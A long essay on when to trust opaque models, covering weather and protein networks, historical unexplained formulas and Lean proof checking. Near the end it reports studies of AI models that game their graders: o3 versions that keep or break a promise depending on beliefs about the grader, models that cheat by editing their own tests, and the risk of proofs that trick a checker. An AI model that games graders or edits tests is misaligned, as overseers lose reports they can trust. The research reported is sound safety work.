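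The random removal shows that having less data did not cause the failure. Nor did a lack of low-pressure examples, because the training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. But those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and their pressure and wind are related differently than in tropical storms. The networks did learn from strong storms in another tropical ocean, where the mechanism is the same. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, networks trained without any strong storms from that region did about as well as those trained on all the data.

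FourCastNet had therefore learned something about strong tropical cyclones that was not tied to a location, but it had not learned a rule that extends to higher intensities, as a law of motion would. The orbit network that failed to extrapolate by Newton's laws had a similar limitation.

Sun and colleagues also checked the balance of forces inside the storms. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, a cyclone should approximately satisfy

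g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. With a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20 degrees latitude, the surface has to rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre outward. The storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation, but FourCastNet's storms violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. This was true even of the networks trained on all the data, which forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the violation cannot by itself explain why the others failed. It does show that a useful forecast can contain winds and pressures that don't fit together.

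### Later work on extremes

By 2026, the evidence on how well AI models forecast extreme weather was mixed. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based models beat AI models at forecasting record-breaking extremes. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studied the locally unprecedented rainfall that flooded Dubai in 2024, and attributed successful forecasts of such events to what a network has learned from similar weather elsewhere. This matches the result for cyclones in a different ocean.

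*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer networks, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on the leading physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Developers had trained these two on ERA5 and then on more detailed data. Both models reproduced the relation between wind and pressure in the detailed data, but not its range of storm strengths, which stayed close to that in ERA5.

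Better data can correct some of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated record of past cyclones as well as general weather data. It has run live since June 2025 and forecasts storm strength better than a specialised physics-based model. This is a strong result for storms like those on record, but it may not hold for storms unlike them.

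Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, produced storms of that kind on purpose. They searched for small changes to the atmosphere before Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would make a learned model turn the storm towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. It may be a realistic warning, but it could also be a model error that the search found, because researchers make adversarial examples in the same way, by searching for small input changes that produce extreme outputs. Starting a physics-based model from the same altered atmosphere would help to tell which.

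Learned models can also respond too little to small changes. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and eventually make detailed forecasts impossible (the butterfly effect). Earlier tests found that they grow far too slowly in Pangu. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether this is a flaw or a feature of accurate AI weather models. The slow growth may do little harm in a forecast of next week's most likely weather, but it would be misleading in a study of how far ahead anyone can forecast.

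### The path and the strength of the same storm

The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the networks trained on the full data. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, and the training data had plenty of examples of those. A forecaster could reasonably use such a network to predict where a storm will land, but not how strong it will be. The usual scores would not reveal this weakness, because the networks did as well as the fully trained ones on global weather and weaker cyclones.

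AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of natural proteins accurately and places most ligands correctly, but it often still places a ligand in a pocket that has been altered so that it can no longer hold one. A drug developer could use its protein structures but check the binding with a simulation or in the laboratory.

The two failures may have a similar origin. Natural pockets that bind ATP nearly always contain the amino acids that hold it, so AlphaFold 3 could fit its training data well without learning what happens when they are missing. FourCastNet's reduced training data likewise contained no tropical cyclones that grew past Category 2. Both networks were reliable when the cause of an outcome had varied in the training data, but not when researchers changed a cause that had hardly varied.

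## Formulas and devices that worked before anyone could explain them

Long before neural networks existed, scientists and engineers relied on rules and devices that nobody could explain. Some reflected real structure, while others had worked only by chance. We now know which were which, so we can ask what evidence available at the time could have distinguished them.

### Balmer's rule for hydrogen

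Hot hydrogen gives off light at certain sharp wavelengths, which appear as coloured lines when a prism spreads the light out. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of these lines very precisely. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, reported a pattern in the four numbers. Dividing each wavelength by 364.56 nanometres (nm) gives almost exactly 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. If we write 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32, the numerators are 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator:

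wavelength = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4)

Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's four visible spectral lines differed from the measured values by at most about one part in 40,000, which he thought was probably within the error of measurement. He offered no reason why hydrogen should follow the formula.

For n = 7, Balmer's rule for hydrogen's spectral lines gives a line at 396.965 nm, which he did not know of. A colleague told him that other researchers had already measured it and several more, some of them in the light of white stars. Balmer compared five additional lines with his rule and found that they fitted well, but less closely than the first four, with a largest error of about one part in 1,400. The measured wavelengths were all slightly shorter than the rule predicted. The instruments were a plausible cause, because different observers disagreed by similar amounts about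 the original four lines. According to YourDictionary's *hydrogen spectrum*, 31 lines measured later, during a total solar eclipse, all agreed with the rule.

Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in 1913. In his model, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and the energy of level n is −E/n², where E is a constant. An electron that drops from level n to level 2 gives off light with energy E × (1/4 − 1/n²). Wavelength is inversely proportional to energy, so it is proportional to n²/(n² − 4), as in Balmer's formula. Bohr could also calculate the formula's 364.56 from known constants such as the electron's mass and charge. Balmer had died in 1898, according to the Linda Hall Library, without learning why his formula worked.

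Balmer also suggested that replacing the 4 in his formula, which is 2², with 3² or 4² would give further series of lines. With 3² and n = 4, the formula gives 364.56 × 16/7, or about 833 nm. The real line is at 1,875 nm, because the constant 364.56 must also be multiplied by 9/4. He could not have learned this from the lines he had, since they all belonged to one series and his formula was right for that whole series.

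### The Titius–Bode rule

In the 18th century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a similar pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. In astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the sun), the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury would need n = −1, which gives 0.55, so the rule makes an exception and assigns it 0.4. It also leaves a gap at 2.8, where nobody knew of a planet.

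| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | Before the rule |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | Before the rule |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | Before the rule |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | Before the rule |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | Before the rule |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 | Before the rule |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

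The rule predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres impressively well, but Neptune is 22% closer to the sun than it predicts. Ceres also turned out to be one of many asteroids, which orbit at a range of distances.

The wrong distance played a part in Neptune's discovery. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used the pull of an unseen planet on Uranus to calculate where that planet must be, and both began by assuming a distance close to the rule's. They still got its direction nearly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) mentions their assumptions among false claims that led to impressive correct predictions.

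### What could have separated the two rules

In 1801 the Titius–Bode rule was short and unexplained, and it had passed two tests on new bodies. Balmer's rule was in much the same position in 1885, having passed tests on five new lines, but it was far more precise. Astronomers could calculate a planet's relative distance from the length of its year, using Kepler's law that the square of the year is proportional to the cube of the distance. Mars takes 1.881 years to go round the sun, which puts it at 1.524 astronomical units. The Titius–Bode rule gives 1.6, which is 5% too large, far more than any error of measurement. Balmer's errors on the first four lines were about as small as measurement allowed.

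One of Balmer's four lines sets the constant in his formula, which leaves three to test it. If a false formula could put each of those three anywhere between 400 and 700 nm, it would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of coming within 0.01 nm of a given line, and about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of doing so for all three. Even if Balmer had tried a million such formulas, the chance that any of them would match all three lines would be about 1 in 3 million, so luck is a poor explanation.

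Setting the numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 2 in the Titius–Bode rule takes three of the six original planets, which leaves three to test it. If a false rule's predictions are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between Mercury and Saturn, the chance of coming within 5% of a given one of those three is about 1 in 32, and the chance of coming that close to all three is about 1 in 33,000. Out of a million false formulas, about 30 would do this well by luck, before we allow for the gap between Mars and Jupiter and the exception for Mercury.

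The successes with Uranus and Ceres were harder to dismiss. If Uranus could have been anywhere from 10 to 40 astronomical units from the Sun, and Ceres anywhere between Mars and Jupiter, a useless rule would come this close to both only about once in 2,000 tries. But the two successes also supported the vaguer claim that each planet tends to be somewhat less than twice as far out as the one before. Anyone who believed only that would have been less surprised by Uranus, and much less surprised by Neptune, which is about 1.6 times as far out as Uranus.

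Balmer's rule had also worked in different settings, since the same series appeared in laboratory tubes and in starlight. The Titius–Bode rule described one solar system, and astronomers would have needed new constants to try it on the moons of Jupiter.

### Epicycles

An *epicycle* is a circle whose centre moves around a larger circle, the *deferent*. Greek astronomers used this arrangement to explain why planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards. Someone can keep adding circles, each centred on a point moving around the last. If circle k has radius rₖ, speed ωₖ and starting angle φₖ, the planet's position at time t is

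x = Σ rₖ cos(ωₖt + φₖ), y = Σ rₖ sin(ωₖt + φₖ)

Enough circles can approximate any repeating path as closely as anyone likes, by a theorem of Fourier analysis. Notes from the University of Pennsylvania describe a model built this way as one that works too well. A path built from 100 circles can pass exactly through any 100 positions recorded at equal intervals, even random ones, so such a fit would be no evidence about the planet.

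The second-century astronomer Ptolemy didn't use epicycles this way. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024) calls the claim that he was practising early Fourier analysis "Good math, bad history". His models had few circles, and models of this kind could fail to match observations. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) describes how astronomers corrected them. With the Earth at the centre of the deferent, all of a planet's backward loops should be the same size and evenly spaced, but they are not. Moving the centre away from the Earth gave the right times and places for the loops but the wrong widths. Ptolemy corrected the widths by adding a second off-centre point.

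His model of Mars then correctly predicted something it was not built to predict. To match the planet's changing speed, he had to choose the direction in which it travels around its epicycle. That choice brings Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of each backward loop, so it should be brightest there, and it is. According to Díez and colleagues, historical records indicate that he did not use Mars's brightness to build the model.

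The prediction succeeded because the epicycle of Mars reproduces the effect of the Earth's own motion around the sun. Ptolemy's model had the changing distance between the two planets roughly right, although it was wrong about what orbits what. His model of the Moon also gave good positions, but it made the Moon's distance vary almost twofold. The Moon should therefore sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, and anyone could see that it doesn't. Checking a quantity that the models were not adjusted to fit supported the Mars model and revealed the error in the Moon model, without any new theory of the planets.

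Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543, but he kept small epicycles, and both his system and Ptolemy's could account for the main facts known at the time. Many historians and philosophers therefore think that his early followers, including Kepler and Galileo, were right by luck. Crupi (2025), in *Proofs and Research Programmes*, argues against this, building on work by Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar. If the Earth is a planet, each of the others must appear to move backwards whenever it overtakes the Earth or the Earth overtakes it. Ptolemy had to add an epicycle to get the same effect. Newton didn't explain the sun-centred system until more than a century after Copernicus, but if Crupi is right, there was already a good reason to prefer it. That reason holds only if a fact that follows from a theory supports it more than a fact the theory was adjusted to fit.

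### Predicting new facts and fitting old ones

Philosophers say that a theory *accommodates* data it was designed to fit, and *predicts* data it fits without having been designed to. In the 19th century, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who predict successfully usually had other good reasons for their theory, and those reasons support it, not the fact that the prediction came before the data.

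Data can support a claim that was built from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Deborah Mayo, in which someone adds up every test score in a class, divides by the number of students and announces the average. That claim could hardly be wrong, even though it was built from the data. The example counters the most extreme view, which is that data give no support at all to a theory built to fit them.

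Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) defended prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 prove correct. We would trust the second person much more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so this person probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. In that version, both forecasts seem about equally credible.

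Lange's explanation is that the alternating sequence is evidently not an arbitrary list. It also has a very short description, as does Balmer's rule, which is why the rule's fit to four known lines was already strong evidence. A network with millions of weights can store a list of answers, so unless somebody can show that the network has a short description, its success on the training data provides about as little evidence as reciting the first 99 tosses.

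Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that predicting new data can be better evidence for a theory than fitting known data, because real data contain errors and a flexible theory can fit the errors as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Annie uses all of it to build her theory, while Penny uses only the first part and then predicts the rest accurately. If we can see both theories and score them on how well they fit, minus a penalty for adjustable parameters, it does not matter who predicted what. If we can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, but Annie's close fit doesn't show whether she did.

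A network that nobody can explain puts us in the second position. We can see every weight, but we can't infer much from their number about how complex the learned rule is. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects the debate with networks that fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data, which makes the fit even harder to interpret. So for an opaque model, success on data it was not fitted to matters much more than it did for Balmer.

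This argument is about fitting noise, so it does not help with shortcuts such as relying on the hospital in the pneumonia study. Mario Alai proposes a stricter standard, which requires the predicted fact to be improbable beforehand and different in kind from the facts used to build the theory. Success on X-rays from Indiana comes closer to meeting this standard than success on more X-rays from Mount Sinai.

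Accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already collected, also has an advantage. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) points out that nobody can have faked data to suit a theory that did not exist yet, whereas someone who has made a prediction has a motive to tamper with the results. Similarly, a developer who chooses the test after training a model could pick one the model is likely to pass, so someone else should supply the new data.

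### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a working circuit that nobody had designed. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Thompson restricted it to a 10 × 10 corner of a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections are set by software. A string of 1,800 bits configured the whole corner.

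A program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played the two tones, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the better ones. After about 4,100 rounds, the output was a steady 0 volts for the low tone and 5 volts for the high one.

Many people had thought this impossible. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within about 5 nanoseconds, whereas even the faster tone took 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 had to stay active. Several of these had no connected path to the output, so someone relying on the wiring diagram would have removed them as useless, but fixing them made the circuit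 perform worse. Fixing one of them damaged its performance severely, although no other cell used the result that cell computed. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

The circuit passed some tests it had not been selected for, giving a steady, correct output at all the frequencies tried above 4.5 kHz and below 1.6 kHz. It was much less robust to changes in its surroundings. During the experiment the chip was at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the high tone became unsteady, and when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the low tone did too. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. It also did worse on another chip of the same model.

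By this report's definitions, the circuit used structure that was genuine for one part of one chip in a warm room, but for use anywhere else it relied partly on accidents of its surroundings. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and voltages, so that no circuit could succeed by depending on one set of conditions.

Later analysis did not fully explain how the circuit measures time, but it showed that the input resets the circuit's logic to the same state in every cycle. An engineer could therefore conclude that faults are unlikely to build up slowly over a long period, without fully understanding how the circuit works.

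### How far the analogy holds

People remember Balmer's rule because Bohr explained it, but few have heard of an earlier, mistaken idea about the same four hydrogen lines. In 1871 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney noticed that the frequencies of three of them are in the ratio 20:27:32, and took them for overtones of a single vibration, like those of a string. The ratio is correct and follows from Balmer's rule, but the fourth line would have to be overtone number 30.24, and overtone numbers must be whole.

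Such selection can make the success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose scientists proposed 1,000 unexplained formulas, 100 of them genuine, and textbooks mention half of the genuine ones and 1% of the others. A reader would meet 50 genuine formulas and 9 false ones, and might conclude that about 85% of unexplained formulas are genuine, when the true figure is 10%. The real numbers are unknown. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, cites Magnus and Callender's similar point that nobody knows what fraction of all proposed theories are true.

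Balmer's rule and a large network are also unexplained in different ways. Anyone could read Balmer's rule, see that it depended only on n, and calculate by hand what it implied for a line nobody had measured, but nobody knew why hydrogen obeyed it. With a large network, people don't know the rule either, so they can't see which inputs it depends on or where it might fail. Thompson's circuit is a closer parallel, and its hidden dependence was the hardest to foresee. But a network is much easier to test than these rules were. Balmer had nine lines and Bode had eight bodies, while a developer can often check a network on thousands of new examples.

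Selecting cases distorts success rates, but a selected case can still show that something is possible. A rule can be right for 28 years before anyone explains it, so a missing explanation is not a reason to reject a model. A rule can also pass two genuine tests and fail the third, and a device can work almost perfectly while depending on something its diagram leaves out. The checks that would have helped in those cases can now be run on networks: comparing a model's errors with measurement error, testing its predictions of quantities it was not fitted to, and changing conditions that supposedly don't matter. To learn how often unexplained models turn out to be right, someone would have to list them before the outcomes are known and follow every one.

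## Trusting checked answers and track records

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a few seconds. Finding the two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the difference is enormous. If an unexplained network outputs the factors of such a number, anyone can check them by multiplying, regardless of how the network found them. A radiologist has no comparable check on a network's diagnosis and has to rely on how well the network has done before.

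### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof of this in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that has held up. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to confirm that such a map could not contain any of them.

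The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof should be *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so he thought belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague, Simon, who at first proves his results in the usual way and later just asserts them. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought we had better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but he considered both to be appeals to authority.

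In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the four-color theorem's proof that a general-purpose checking program called Coq had verified step by step, including the computer's part. People still had to trust Coq, so the objection to relying on a computer still applied, but with less force. They no longer had to trust a program written for this one theorem, and Coq's users had already tried it on many unrelated ones. Proofs that people could check by hand had also been wrong, as Kempe's was.

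### How Lean checks a proof

Anthropic and OpenAI use a newer checker, Lean, for their AI-written proofs. Lean turns a proof into a *proof object*, a complete record of its steps in a fixed logical language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows the rules.

Suppose the theorem is "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". A valid proof object splits the given proof of "A and B" into a proof of A and a proof of B, then joins them in the opposite order. The kernel confirms that the first half of the joined proof proves B and the second half proves A. It would reject a proof object that joined them in the original order. The kernel receives only the proof object, so its verdict does not depend on the programs that produced that object, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A mathematician, a search program or an unexplained network could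 have written the proof.

Some precautions are still necessary. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. Lean records an unfinished step as an extra axiom, so a user can find gaps by listing the axioms a proof relies on. The strictest check uses a program called Comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel, and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

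### Two results from November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, or *matrix*. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the permanent adds up every product that takes one number from each row and column, while the determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant much faster, in roughly n³ steps for an n × n matrix.

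The new proofs show that nothing comparable exists for the permanent. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's paper proves that calculating it by additions and multiplications takes at least

2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log n, no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

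Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Hardly anyone will read all of this, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the checking well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

OpenAI's proof about multiplying matrices came out the next day. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, which means doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, which would multiply it by 4. Someone who judged the proof by whether its conclusion sounded right might have rejected it.

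People have since worked through part of this result. OpenAI had released the faster method in October, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes several human proofs of it that followed. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method and gives an explicit algorithm. The proof that no method can do better takes 111 pages and depends on other new papers.

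### One theorem at a time

A checked proof is evidence about one theorem, not about the model that wrote it. OpenAI's October collection contained 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. The company later withdrew three papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. The same effort had produced both correct and faulty proofs, so a reader could not have told them apart by their source.

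Checking can also hide a high error rate. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts to prove a certain theorem are correct. If the model makes 500 independent attempts and a checker discards the failures, at least one correct proof will remain with 99.3% probability. Every proof the developer publishes will be correct, but someone who ran the same model once without the checker would get an incorrect proof 99% of the time.

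A checked theorem also does not support a more ambitious claim that resembles it. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question about the limits of computers, but it concerns only computations that add and multiply. Computational Complexity explains that the new result does not settle what ordinary programs can do, since they can use other operations on numbers.

### Whether the statement is the right one

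Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

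That mistake would do little harm, because the statement is false and Lean would accept no proof of it. A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who wrote "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal would also have included 3 and 5. If the theorem says that such a pair exists, a model could prove it with a pair the writer didn't intend.

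Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and when the Xena post was written, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement being right is Axiom's proof itself, since a careless definition would probably have made the statement false.

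The Lean theorem may also cover less than the paper. For around 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's collection, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The matrix result has a smaller gap. Maier points out that the paper allows algorithms to divide, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, in infinite number systems, removing the divisions leaves the exponent unchanged. The Lean theorem also omits the paper's minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2.

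### Faults in the checker

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar discovered one that let a specially written program prove any statement, true or false. According to a Lean release note (2026), the trick worked even with Comparator. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

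Using two kernels, like using any two models, helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. Lean's developers later fixed another bug and found that Nanoda had accepted the same false proof. They believed a third kernel, from the project *Lean4Lean* (2024), would have rejected it. That project uses Lean to prove parts of a kernel correct and has uncovered one such bug.

A proof written in good faith is unlikely to run into faults like these by accident. The risk is greater if a company trains a model by rewarding every proof the checker accepts, because a proof that tricks the checker earns the same reward as a real one. The risk is fairly easy to reduce, since anyone can run a stored proof again after the developers fix a bug, or with another kernel. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) did this for a central part of the matrix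 proof, and two kernels accepted all 95,910 of that part's definitions and theorems.

### Relying on a process nobody can follow

A proof checker cannot verify a diagnosis or a forecast of next week's weather. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's abilities make it impossible to know all of those things. For example, a person reading one step per second would need more than 30 million years to follow a simulation with 10¹⁵ steps.

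Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that we can be justified in believing an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. People with good eyesight know that there is a tree in front of them without knowing how vision works. Durán and Formanek call their view *computational reliabilism*, and propose four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

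- tests of whether the program does its calculations correctly and whether the results match measurements
- checks of whether the results survive changes to the model's assumptions
- the successes and failures of the methods that went into it
- the judgement of experts

Later versions extend the view to machine learning. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021, and added that a doctor who is justified in believing a reliable system may still need further reasons to act on its predictions. In more recent work, Durán also counts the scientific practice around an algorithm, and how a research community comes to accept it, as evidence of its reliability.

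In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan asks whether an opaque model can help us understand the world. She argues that the obstacle is usually *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Someone can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how its author wrote the loop. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to what they know. Another network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It was about as opaque as the first, but there was little evidence for the proposed explanation that hormones before birth affect both facial features and sexual orientation.

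Sullivan is right that no one could have obtained that evidence by reading a network's weights. But even if moles are linked to cancer, a particular network may not use that link. Dermatologists often photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, and researchers found a network that was more likely to classify a mole as malignant if the photo included a ruler. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart also object that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak sense of "understanding", and argue that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires understanding the network.

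The weak sense may be enough for deciding whether to rely on a model. Researchers could cover the rulers and measure accuracy again, which would give evidence about the link without explaining the network. For the pneumonia classifier that detects hundreds of faint signs, they could check whether a patient's score rises as the disease develops and falls with recovery. They would have to use X-rays from the same ward and machine, so that differences in equipment could not explain the changes in score.

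### Which cases a track record covers

A track record is evidence only about relevantly similar cases. In an extreme example from mathematics, a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers there are up to x gives a slightly high answer for every x up to 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low an answer for infinitely many larger values.

Suppose a classifier has correctly classified 3,000 patients in a row. If they are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it misclassifies fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients in the population they came from. Suppose also that 2% of patients at another hospital have an implant that none of the 3,000 had, and that the classifier misclassifies half of those with the implant. Its error rate at that hospital is at least 1%, ten times the limit, and we could not have learned this from its record.

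It is also unclear which group of models should be used to judge a classifier's track record. The same classifier belongs to "networks that read chest X-rays", "networks tested at Mount Sinai" and many other groups with different success rates. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and it affects every theory that justifies beliefs by the reliability of their source.

A reliabilist can reply that a process's reliability is always relative to certain conditions, and that past success is only one of the four sources of evidence for reliability. Testing the process under different conditions shows how far its reliability extends, and experts often know which differences matter. We rely on thermometers and experienced doctors in the same way.

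This reply works well for a thermometer, because engineers know what disturbs it, but less well for a network whose features nobody has identified. A radiologist can't judge whether a new X-ray machine alters several hundred faint signs that no radiologist has seen. Trust then has to depend mostly on the conditions the record covers, so a record from many varied hospitals is much better evidence than a longer one from the same two.

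### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

With a general-purpose AI system, whether two cases are similar can depend on what the system infers about them. A model that has learned to earn its grader's approval may stop behaving well when the grader is mistaken or absent. An apparent goal can therefore be a shortcut, like recognising the hospital.

Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment in which versions of OpenAI's o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed about the grader. It was part of a larger study that mostly used choices that hardly matter, such as whether to put text in a program in single or double quotation marks. They trained each copy of a model on about 20 million tokens of invented memos, articles and papers.

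The documents always gave two parties opposite preferences, because early trials that described only one party's preference were ambiguous. A model that starts using single quotes after learning that the grader likes them may have concluded that users like them too. In one such trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. When the documents also state that users prefer double quotes, a switch to single quotes cannot be an attempt to please users.

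Let R₁ be how often a model uses single quotes when it believes that the grader prefers them and users prefer double quotes, and R₂ how often it does so when it believes the reverse. The researchers calculated

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. Log odds are useful here because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, the late version's rates of 87% and 9% in the promise experiment differ by about 4.2, and the early version's rates of 40% and 24% differ by about 0.7.

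Højmark and colleagues measured four versions of a model from the same training run on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap changed much less. If later versions had only absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have grown.

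The researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. It usually identified which party they had trained a model to please, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Redwood Research, a non-profit, supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that scored their code. On one style choice, one of these models shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

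This is good evidence that training on rewards can teach a model to follow its grader. However, the o3 results come from a single run without safety training, so they do not show how often released models do this. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because a model sometimes fails to recall the invented facts during a task.

### Models that recognise tests

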